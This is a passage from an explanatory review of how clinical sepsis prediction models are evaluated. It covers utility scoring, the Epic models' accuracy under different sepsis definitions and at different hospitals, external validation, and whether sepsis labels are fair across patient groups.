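| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Any hour, patient without sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The organisers added up the points for all patients and hours, then rescaled the total:

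Utility score = (model's total − total with no alerts) ÷ (best possible total − total with no alerts)

A perfect model scores 1 and a model that never alerts scores 0. A negative score means that, by this measure, the model is worse for patients than having no alerts.

The last column shows that the choice between alerting and staying silent affects the score most three hours after onset. Each hour of false alarm loses only 0.05 points, while a correct alert at the hour of onset gains 1.67 points over silence, enough to offset 33 hours of false alarms. Tuning a model for this score therefore favours frequent alerts.

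Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, describe the model that finished sixth. They proved that maximising the utility score is the same as minimising errors weighted by the gain or loss at each hour, and trained their decision trees with those weights. In one test group, at the threshold with the highest utility, 45% of patients without sepsis triggered at least one alarm. Among the septic patients the model detected, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, far too early to earn any points.

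The team attribute the many early alarms to the utility function. It penalises an error at onset 33 times as heavily as a false alarm long before it, so raising many early false alarms is worthwhile if it slightly improves the score at the end. This convincingly explains the number of alarms, but their early timing may also have another cause. Of 407 septic patients, 283 had a higher score 15 hours before onset than at onset, so the model may have been detecting patients who were very ill throughout.

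A utility score can also peak at a different threshold from other measures. In *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting*, Mohammad, Arunachalam and colleagues (2024) tested a decision-tree model on patients from across a New York hospital system. The model's utility score was highest (0.64) at a threshold of 0.1, the lowest they tried, where 47% of flagged patients had sepsis. Its F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, was highest at 0.4, where 84% of flagged patients had sepsis but the utility score was only 0.44. The team recommended a threshold of 0.3, where neither score was at its highest.

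In the Challenge itself, the winning team had a utility score of 0.43 in each of the two hospital systems that had supplied training data and −0.12 in a third that had not. All top five teams scored below zero in the third system. Ranking the teams by AUROC gave nearly the same order in the third system as in the other two, with rank correlations of about 0.94 (1 means an identical order and 0 no relation). The correlation was close to zero when the teams were ranked by utility score.

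The alert threshold is a likely explanation. The utility score depends on it, and the teams had no data from the third system to help them set it. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it could not reveal the problem. This is a strong argument for reporting a utility score or something like it, even if the points it assigns are debatable. Reyna and colleagues chose the points to reflect "the broad clinical realities" of treatment, rather than basing them on measured benefits and harms, and say hospitals can substitute their own values.

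### Matching the method to the clinical question

| Clinical question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How many hours ahead do patients who will develop sepsis start to look different? | Fixed-time grading at several horizons, with onset matching |
| Does the model flag a septic patient at least once before onset, and how many other patients does it flag? | Highest-score grading, with both groups observed for similar periods |
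| If an alert sounds now, how likely is sepsis in the next six hours? | PPV under hourly grading, with a six-hour horizon |
| How many alarms will staff hear on a shift? | Alarm counts over every hour of every stay, with any silencing applied |
| Are the early alerts worth the false alarms? | A utility score or net benefit, with values the hospital has chosen |

Fixed-time results are the hardest to apply at the bedside, because nobody there knows when a patient is six hours from onset. The Berlin team prefer hourly grading without onset matching, since a real system keeps running until the patient leaves. This is surely the right way to count alarms, but when judging how well a model separates patients, the hours before discharge can raise the AUROC without helping anyone make a difficult decision. On MIMIC-IV, those hours accounted for the difference between 0.84 and 0.78, and the lower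 figure is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics.

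## Do models hold up across definitions, hospitals and ICUs?

A model's accuracy can change with the definition of sepsis, the ward and the hospital, even when the scoring method stays the same. Dutta and colleagues provide the best evidence on definitions and wards. They tested the second Epic model under three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits in Massachusetts, and reported results separately for the emergency department, ordinary wards and intensive care.

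### One model, three definitions

The team trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from the first five months of 2023, using Sepsis-3 labels. They ran it at nine hospitals, ranging from large academic centres to very small community hospitals, from March to August 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence the cultures and antibiotics that later determined the labels.

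The table gives the results per visit. The PPV and lead time are for a threshold that balances sensitivity against false alarms.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC compared with guessing | 8 times | 13 times | 6 times |
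| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, although the team had trained it on Sepsis-3. The most likely reason is that SEP-1 requires inflammatory signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, which appear directly in the vital signs and laboratory results the model receives. The team dated Sepsis-3 onset to a culture or antibiotic, which a doctor can order before the readings look alarming. SEP-1 onset also came later, so the model had more data to work with.

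The AUPRC is highest under Sepsis-3 because it depends on how common sepsis is. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.029 under Sepsis-3 and 0.012 under SEP-1, and relative to these baselines the model did better under SEP-1. The PPV also rises with incidence. A looser definition can therefore raise a model's AUPRC and PPV by labelling more patients as septic, even if some of them had no infection.

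ASE gave the lowest figures except for incidence, which fell between those of the other two definitions. Its median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival, when the model had little data. Patients also have to receive four days of antibiotics to qualify, which depends on decisions doctors make long after the prediction.

Under Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold was a score of 9 out of 100. It flagged 21% of visits and found 82% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Increasing the threshold raised the PPV, but never above 50%. The scores were also poorly calibrated. Predicted and observed risks differed by about 5 percentage points on average, which is a lot when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

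### The effect of patients who go home

In 68% of the visits, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted to that hospital. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the model easily ranked them below the patients who did. The AUROC was usually lower within the groups of admitted patients.

| Type of visit | Visits | Share with Sepsis-3 | AUROC, Sepsis-3 | AUROC, SEP-1 | AUROC, ASE |
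|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Emergency department only | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

A rough calculation using only the two largest groups shows how the patients who left from the emergency department raise the overall AUROC. Among patients without sepsis, 78% left and 22% were admitted, so about 78% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between a septic patient and one who left. In nearly all the others, both patients were admitted, because hospitals admitted 92% of septic patients. When both were admitted, the model ranked the septic patient higher 75% of the time. To reach 0.89 overall, it would only need to rank septic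 patients above those who left about 93% of the time, which is plausible when most of those who left were fairly well.

The effect is even stronger under ASE. Only 6 of the 135,163 patients who left met that definition, because it requires four days of recorded hospital antibiotics, which someone who goes home the same day is very unlikely to complete. A model can therefore do well under ASE largely by predicting who will be admitted. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the model's AUROC was only 0.69.

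A model's alerts can be more reliable in a group where its AUROC is lower. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold under Sepsis-3 gave a PPV of 19.5%, compared with 11.4% for all visits, because sepsis was more than three times as common in this group. But the model flagged 36% of these patients and missed 31% of the sepsis cases.

### Why ranking is harder in intensive care

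Dutta and colleagues also evaluated every prediction by whether Sepsis-3 onset followed within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Dutta and colleagues attribute the fall to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients. Nearly everyone in an ICU has abnormal readings and a fairly high risk of sepsis, which makes patients harder for the model to tell apart.

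This would limit even a model that predicted each patient's risk exactly. Suppose half the patients in one unit have a 1% risk and half have a 19% risk, while in another unit half have an 8% risk and half have a 12% risk. The average risk is 10% in both units, but the model's AUROC would be 0.75 in the first and 0.56 in the second.

The triage results follow the same pattern. The AUROC was 0.95 among the "less urgent" patients, only 0.1% of whom had sepsis, and 0.74 in the most urgent group.

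Other factors probably contribute besides the narrower range of risk. In the Dutch ICUs, fewer than a third of the patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria during their stay had a probable or definite infection, and wrong labels move even a good model's AUROC towards 0.5. The Epic model was also trained on all kinds of hospital visits, most of them outside intensive care, so it may have learned little about infections from ventilators and catheters.

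Training on ICU patients alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, though. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 for neural networks that predicted sepsis six hours ahead, each trained and tested on the same ICU database. The Epic model's 0.76 is therefore fairly ordinary for intensive care, and a hospital will probably see less than the headline 0.89 in its ICU.

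### The Epic models at other hospitals

The first Epic model was already in wide use when Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of it in 2021, using a definition of sepsis based on SEP-1. Dutta and colleagues cite the results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. This means that, at the chosen threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the cases and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. The same model had an AUROC of 0.83 in a later study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which again shows how much the definition can matter.

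The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it ran both versions on the same patients, with the same Sepsis-3 labels. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. The second version did better in all four, but its results also varied a good deal.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
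| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median length of visit | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at Emory and MetroHealth, where more sepsis began in the emergency department and visits were generally much shorter. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside hospital. The many short visits by patients without sepsis probably also make ranking easier, as in Massachusetts. The model's predictions for a given patient may therefore be no worse in Michigan, where the mix of patients is harder to rank.

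The thresholds matter more in daily use. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own records, and the threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many of the cases that could be detected with a threshold of 14. Even hospitals that use the same product have to set the threshold from their own data.

### From one database to another

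External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Moor and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 ICU sepsis studies and found only three that had done it, and González Garcés and colleagues still called it infrequent in 2026. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) searched more widely, including models that predict any kind of sudden deterioration, and found external validation in 84 of 572 studies (14.7%).

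In those 84 studies, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of them and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The drop may be larger for a sepsis model that moves between countries. Most of the 572 studies predicted death, which is far easier to record than sepsis, and 43% of the validated studies used only data from MIMIC and eICU, which are both American.

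Three studies of sepsis or septic shock compare a model from elsewhere with one trained on the same database as the test patients:

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, model from elsewhere | AUROC, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moor and colleagues | The other databases | Average of four databases | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* | eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.77 | 0.82 |
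| *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* | Three other databases | MIMIC-IV | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Tan and colleagues | Boston | Amsterdam | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Tan and colleagues | Amsterdam | Boston | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Moor and colleagues used databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. For each external test, they ran the models trained on the other databases and used the highest score in each hour. At 80% sensitivity, the PPV fell from 39% with local models to 29% with models from the other databases. The median lead time fell from 3.7 hours to about 1.75.

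Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested a neural network on MIMIC-III and the Amsterdam database. They predicted septic shock under an older definition based on inflammatory signs, so their figures can't be compared directly with the others. The local result for Boston also comes from the model's original developers, who prepared the data themselves. Even so, the model trained in Amsterdam scored 0.60 in Boston, which is poor. One likely reason is that Amsterdam had only about a tenth as many patients with septic shock to train on.

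### Patients, records or labels?

A change in AUROC between hospitals does not show how well a model has transferred, because the new patients may be easier or harder to rank. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, a model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, while a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on the same MIMIC-IV patients. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, where the locally trained model scored 0.075 higher than the eICU model did on eICU. The eICU model therefore scored slightly higher on MIMIC-IV than on its own data, but still 0.055 below the model trained there.

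The patients in these databases differ greatly. In Amsterdam, 72% of admissions were surgical, compared with 19% in eICU. The typical ICU stay lasted 24 hours in the Dutch and Swiss data and nearly twice as long in the American data. Such differences can make prediction harder in some databases than in others. Comparing a model trained elsewhere with one trained locally accounts for this, because both are tested on the same patients and labels.

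The remaining gap can come from differences in how hospitals record data. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was missing from 0.5% of the Boston data used by Tan and colleagues and 86.5% of the Amsterdam data. Their program carried the last result forward or, if there was none, filled in the Amsterdam average. A Boston model that had learned to rely on this test therefore received the same value for most Amsterdam patients. Laboratory tests in general became less useful when models were moved to a different hospital, while breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness partly made up for the loss.

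Some of those gaps may have arisen during data preparation instead of at the bedside. Tan and colleagues removed records they could not convert to common units. Haemoglobin was sparse in their Amsterdam data, although ICUs measure it routinely. If data preparation did cause some of the gaps, improving it could recover part of the lost accuracy without any change to the model.

Differences in labels are the third possible cause. For eICU and the Swiss database, Moor and colleagues had to infer infection from antibiotics alone. When this rule and the usual one were both applied to MIMIC-III, they agreed on 69% of the suspected infections that either one found. They agreed less closely in the Amsterdam data. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on the Swiss database therefore has to predict a somewhat different event in different patients. The Boston model whose score fell from 0.84 to 0.67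 in Berlin had the same problem.

The Massachusetts results suggest how large this effect could be. Changing only the definition, with the same model and visits, changed the AUROC by 0.09, about as much as the average loss Moor and colleagues found between databases. Their two labelling rules are more alike than SEP-1 and ASE, so the label probably explains only part of that loss. An external test that changes both the label and the database can't show how much.

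Combining hospitals in one test can also hide a loss of performance. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on both databases, it scored 0.75 on Boston patients, 0.84 on Amsterdam patients and 0.86 on the two groups together. They describe this as stable performance, but the higher combined score could also come from the difference in how common septic shock labels were. These labels applied to 8.8% of the hours in Boston and 0.55% in Amsterdam. In about half of all comparisons between a positive and a negative hour, the positive hour came from Boston and the negative hour from Amsterdam. A model could therefore raise its combined score by giving Boston patients higher risk scores, which would not help a doctor in either city.

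### Local retraining or a general model?

The best evidence for local retraining comes from Moor and colleagues. They later retrained their models on 10% of the patients at each new site, and the average AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.807, recovering about half the performance lost at new sites.

The Epic studies suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second Epic model without local training at three other Boston-area hospitals. Its PPV was 14.5% at 62% sensitivity. The locally trained version in the study by Dutta and colleagues had a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity, even though sepsis was slightly less common in that study. Some of that difference may come from local training, but the two teams also labelled sepsis and selected scores differently. The study by Wong and colleagues can't isolate the effect of local training, because all four of its health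 systems had adjusted the model before using it.

A local model doesn't necessarily go out of date quickly. The Massachusetts model was trained on visits that ended more than nine months before the test began, and its accuracy showed no decline over the following five and a half months. Changes in clinical testing or prescribing could still make it less accurate later.

However, retraining takes time, money and data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a study of a model that Dutch hospitals use to plan discharges from intensive care, describes local implementation as slow and expensive, and says that hospitals with little data may find it difficult. The smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in over five months, far too few to train a complex model from scratch.

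For such hospitals, a general model trained on several databases is a reasonable choice. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, training on the other databases combined was usually about as accurate as training on the best single one, and a hospital could not have known in advance which one that was. The combined sepsis models still scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than local ones on both American databases. Five training methods meant to help models transfer did no better overall than combining the data, and one of them cut the AUROC for sepsis to between 0.56 and 0.62. Moor and colleagues found that combining the scores of separately trained models worked as well as combining the records, so hospitals may be able to share models without sharing patient data.

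Adding data from elsewhere can make a model less accurate at a hospital that has enough data of its own. When Boston patients were added to the Amsterdam training data, the AUROC in Amsterdam fell from 0.89 to 0.84. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and concluded that outside models or data help only when local data are scarce or unavailable. It also found that simpler models transferred more reliably than complex ones, which tended to learn local patterns. That study predicted death, length of stay and readmission, so its findings may not fully apply to sepsis.

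Every hospital can at least set its own threshold and correct the predicted risks, which takes data from far fewer patients than retraining does. The general models in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* often overestimated risk, even where they ranked patients well. A badly set threshold may explain why the leading PhysioNet Challenge models had negative utility scores in the unseen hospital system.

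Full retraining may also raise a model's AUROC by more than it improves the detection of sepsis. The hospital trains and tests the new model on labels from its own records, and those labels depend on when its doctors take cultures and start antibiotics. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting these local habits more accurately. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the general and retrained models on a sample of cases whose charts doctors had reviewed for infection.

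## Are the labels fair to all patients?

Labels that depend on doctors' habits can be less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose two people arrive with the same infection and the same degree of kidney failure. Doctors take a blood culture from one and start antibiotics, but they attribute the other's symptoms to dehydration and give only fluids. A Sepsis-3 program labels only the first patient septic. If doctors make this mistake more often with, say, patients who speak little English, the labels will undercount sepsis in that group.

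### Missing tests and missing cases

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups. Nobody knows whether untested patients have the disease, but researchers usually record them as not having it. The paper gives sepsis models as an example.

A difference in testing rates can be harmless, because a group with less disease needs fewer tests. The team use "undertesting" to mean that patients at equal risk have different chances of being tested. This can happen even if overall testing rates are the same. If doctors take cultures from 10% of patients in each of two groups, and one group has far more infections, they are probably undertesting that group.

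Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. A model trained on such labels may give low scores to patients in the undertested group. Doctors who trust the scores then test those patients even less, so the next set of training data contains even fewer of their cases.

Undertesting doesn't always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately. The team show that the model should rank both groups equally well if they have the same range of measurements and those measurements have the same relation to disease. If the range differs, accuracy can still be equal when the undertested group is at lower risk. But that proof assumes the measurements perfectly separate sick patients from healthy ones, which isn't true of sepsis. Equal ranking accuracy also doesn't help the patients whose disease went unrecorded.

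A simple example shows how missing labels affect a model's measured accuracy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 true cases of sepsis. Doctors test group A more readily, so 90 of its cases are labelled, compared with 70 in group B. Nobody without sepsis is labelled. In each group, the model flags 80 true cases and 160 patients without sepsis, and it is equally likely to flag a true case whether or not doctors tested for it.

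| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled cases | 90 | 70 |
| Uncounted cases | 10 | 30 |
| Patients flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged patients with a label | 72 | 56 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Measured PPV | 30% | 23% |
| True PPV | 33% | 33% |

The measured sensitivity is correct in both groups, but it doesn't show that 30 sepsis cases in group B went unrecorded. The measured PPV wrongly makes the model appear to raise more false alarms in group B, where 24 of the apparent false alarms are patients with unrecorded sepsis, compared with 8 in group A. If a hospital raised the alert threshold for group B to make the two PPVs match, the model would miss more true cases in the group whose doctors already miss the most.

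A real model may also find tested cases more easily, because its inputs can reflect a doctor's suspicion. Suppose it flags 90% of the labelled cases but only 30% of the true cases that were not labelled. Sensitivity measured against the labels is then 90% in both groups, although the model finds 84 of the 100 true cases in group A and only 72 of the 100 in group B.

### Do doctors test some groups less?

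*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data and at the University of Michigan. The study paired visits by patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score, which gave 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

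| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in Boston (points) | Difference in Michigan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Testing a patient less can affect both parts of the Sepsis-3 label. A culture counts towards suspected infection, and the blood count and metabolic panel supply the platelet and creatinine results for the SOFA score. If those results are missing, they usually score 0, the same as normal results.

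The differences are small, and the troponin result shows that doctors did not order fewer tests of every kind for Black patients. The study had no true diagnoses, so it can't show whether doctors missed infections in Black patients or took unnecessary cultures from White patients. Triage scores might be biased, but the results were similar when the team matched patients without using the scores.

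The best evidence from intensive care is about a different test, lactate. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) studied lactate testing in 15,601 ICU patients in Boston who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. After adjustment for severity and other differences, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of being tested on the first day. Women were as likely as men to have a first-day test, but had about 6% fewer measurements over the whole stay. Privately insured patients had about 7% more. Testing did not clearly differ by English proficiency.

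This is somewhat reassuring about testing once doctors have recognised a possible infection. But patients had to meet Sepsis-3 to enter the study, so it excluded those whose infection nobody suspected. The higher rate in Black patients might reflect undertesting at an earlier stage. If doctors took cultures from Black patients only when they were more obviously ill, the Black patients who met Sepsis-3 would be sicker and need more lactate tests. The adjustment for SOFA score makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

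Lactate is not part of the Sepsis-3 rule either. Neither study compared culture rates by language or insurance, or measured antibiotic prescribing, which matters as much as cultures for the label. There is therefore evidence of a small racial difference in emergency culture rates at two hospitals, but little evidence about which ICU patients go without a label.

### Hiding labels on purpose

To measure how undertesting affects a sepsis model, researchers need to know which untested patients had sepsis. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, got around this problem by hiding labels they already had. They used 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, and treated the recorded Sepsis-3 labels as true. The models used 13 inputs from the first three hours to distinguish patients who developed sepsis in the next eight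 hours from those who never did.

The researchers then invented several rules, based on the signs in qSOFA, for deciding who would get a test. In the main comparison, one group was 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other. They counted every untested patient as not having sepsis.

Their correction first trains a model only on tested patients and uses it to give each untested patient a probability of sepsis instead of a definite "no". It then retrains the model on everyone, updates the probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. During retraining, it lowers an untested patient's estimated risk more if doctors usually test similar patients, because a recorded "no" is stronger evidence where testing is common.

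Across the invented testing rules, the corrected model had a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the original labels and 0.593 for the best alternative correction. A model trained on just one of the two groups scored 0.342, worse than guessing, because the hidden labels had obscured the real pattern.

The correction was less successful at equalizing accuracy. The researchers measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves (the curves used to calculate the AUROC), which is 0 if the model performs identically in both groups. The corrected model's median gap was 0.105, compared with 0.070 and 0.088 for two other methods. The model trained on all the original labels had a larger gap than the corrected one, so complete labels do not guarantee equal accuracy.

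The experiment shows that undertesting can do serious damage and that a correction can undo some of it. Because the researchers chose the amount of undertesting, the experiment doesn't show how much occurs in practice. Even the best model here was too inaccurate to be much use at the bedside.

### Errors in the organ scores

Patients who have every test can still get the wrong label if a measurement is less accurate for their group. Pulse oximeters are the best-documented example. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip devices on 903 ventilated patients in 24 English ICUs. The study measured skin tone with an instrument and compared each oximeter reading with an arterial blood sample taken at the same time.

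Oxygen saturation readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for darker skin were still above 94%, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. The study tested inexpensive devices made for home use, not the ICUs' own monitors.

Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) describes a study in which oximeters read too low on average in ICU patients but were worst at detecting low oxygen in patients with dark skin. The study enrolled 631 patients in San Francisco and measured their skin pigmentation, according to ConsultantLive's *skin pigmentation may impact capability of pulse oximeters*. The average error therefore varies between devices and settings, but both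 studies found that low oxygen was harder to detect in patients with darker skin.

Oximeter errors matter more now that SOFA-2 accepts oximeter readings when there is no arterial sample. A reading that is one point too high usually changes the oxygen ratio by only about 1%, which affects the score only if the patient is near a threshold. The same error can change the score much more when it raises the reading to 98%, because a program may use the oximeter only when it reads below 98%, as *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* explains. For example, a patient on high-flow oxygen who is breathing 55% oxygen and has a saturation of 97% has a ratio of 176, which scores 3 points. If the oximeter shows 98% instead, the program can't use the reading, and with no earlier value to carry forward it scores the lungs 0.

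Zhu and colleagues found that about half of the American patients labelled septic only by SOFA-2 met the conditions for using an oximeter reading. A June 2026 commentary, *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, welcomes the use of these readings as more equitable because many hospitals cannot easily measure arterial oxygen. Accepting the readings should reveal more cases of lung failure in every group, but probably a smaller share of the missed cases in patients with darker skin.

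Creatinine can cause the opposite error, a false sepsis label. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, note that Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with equivalent kidney function. In their data from 111,885 American ICU encounters, 20.4% of Black patients and 11.9% of White patients had a history of kidney disease. Assuming a baseline SOFA score of zero may therefore produce more false labels in Black patients. Measuring the change from each patient's earlier creatinine would avoid most of these errors.

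Muscle produces creatinine, so women and frail patients tend to start with lower levels. They can lose a good deal of kidney function before their creatinine reaches 1.2 mg/dL, the threshold for the first SOFA kidney point.

The main concern with bilirubin is missing tests. In the SOFA-2 subgroup study, 58% of the 64,015 ICU patients had no bilirubin result, and their livers were scored as normal. Miller and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how the liver score related to death. The study of emergency testing can't show whether doctors order bilirubin equally often across patient groups, because it combined basic metabolic panels, which don't include bilirubin, with comprehensive ones, which do.

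To score the Glasgow Coma Scale, a nurse asks the patient questions and gives simple instructions. An alert patient who doesn't share a language with the nurse might lose two points for answers that seem inappropriate and one for not following an instruction. The total would be 12 instead of 15, which adds 2 SOFA points, enough on its own to meet the organ-dysfunction criterion for Sepsis-3. The nurse might also mistake real confusion for a language problem.

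There is little evidence on whether the labels are fair to all patients. In the SOFA-2 subgroup study, the score predicted death in the ICU with an AUROC of 0.73 for patients whose main language was not English and 0.77 for English speakers. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers considered clinically meaningful. They did not test the consciousness score separately, so the difference could come from the effect of language on that score, but it could equally come from differences in care or record-keeping.

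### Does SOFA predict death equally well?

Most research on the fairness of SOFA examines whether the same score carries the same risk of death in different groups. This was urgent during the COVID-19 pandemic because many American plans for rationing intensive care gave priority to patients with low scores.

Miller and colleagues found that Black patients were slightly less likely to die than White patients with the same SOFA score, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Most of the difference came from the kidney score. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score, but 9% higher odds at the same platelet score. There was no significant difference for the other four organs.

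Age explains part of the pattern. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a 2025 study of patients on life support, compared actual deaths with those SOFA predicted. In the group used to develop its score, 20.5% of Black patients died, while SOFA predicted 23.6%. For White patients, the figures were 25.9% and 22.9%. Adding age moved the predictions to 22.7% and 24.6%, closer to the actual death rates in both groups but still too high for Black patients and too low for White patients.

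*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) found no systematic difference between ethnic groups in how well SOFA and two other scores ranked patients by risk of death, but the scores overestimated deaths most in Black and Hispanic patients. For SOFA-2, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 in Asian patients to 0.79 in Black patients, and no group differed significantly from White patients. The AUROC was 0.77 for both men and women, although women died somewhat more often than their scores predicted.

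In the SOFA-2 study, AUROC varied most with age, from 0.85 for patients under 45 to 0.72 for those aged 75 or over. Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, 14.3% of the total, died nearly twice as often as patients overall (14.1% against 7.2%), and SOFA-2 underestimated their risk. Several of the fairness studies described here exclude such patients, and so may leave out some of the people at greatest risk.

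None of this tests the infection part of the sepsis label. The kidney results suggest that Black patients may gain some SOFA points without new organ failure, while the culture results suggest that some of their infections may go unrecorded. Because the first error adds labels and the second removes them, they can offset each other in a group's recorded incidence. If a group has 10 false labels and 10 missing ones, its recorded incidence is correct, but 20 patients are mislabelled.

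### What the subgroup results can show

Dutta and colleagues reported the second Epic model's accuracy separately for each group in Massachusetts. These are the results under Sepsis-3:

| Group | Visits | Recorded incidence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23,709 | 2.1% | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| White | 138,082 | 3.3% | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Asian | 6,940 | 3.0% | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Hispanic | 31,810 | 1.7% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
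| Not Hispanic | 159,669 | 3.1% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Women | 108,763 | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Men | 89,731 | 3.6% | 0.88 | 0.24 |

On these figures, the model ranked patients by risk more accurately among Black patients than among White patients. But undertesting can raise or lower a group's AUROC, depending on which cases are missing. If doctors miss patients with subtle symptoms, the remaining cases are obvious and easy to rank, so the AUROC rises. If doctors miss patients who are plainly ill, the model gives high scores to people recorded as free of sepsis, and the AUROC falls. A model can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.92 with either good or bad labels.

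The gap in incidence doesn't settle the matter either. Wong and colleagues found the same direction at all four of their health systems, where the published counts give these rates:

| Recorded sepsis | Michigan | Oregon | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| White patients | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.3% |

A gap like this could arise even if the labels were fair. Sepsis is more common in older people, and the Black patients in the study of emergency testing were typically nine years younger than the White patients before matching. They also had less urgent triage scores on average, and hospitals admitted fewer of them. If more of their visits were for minor complaints, that could explain both the lower incidence and the higher AUROC, as it seems to across triage levels. However, it does not explain the result for Asian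 patients, who had a higher AUROC than White patients despite nearly the same incidence.

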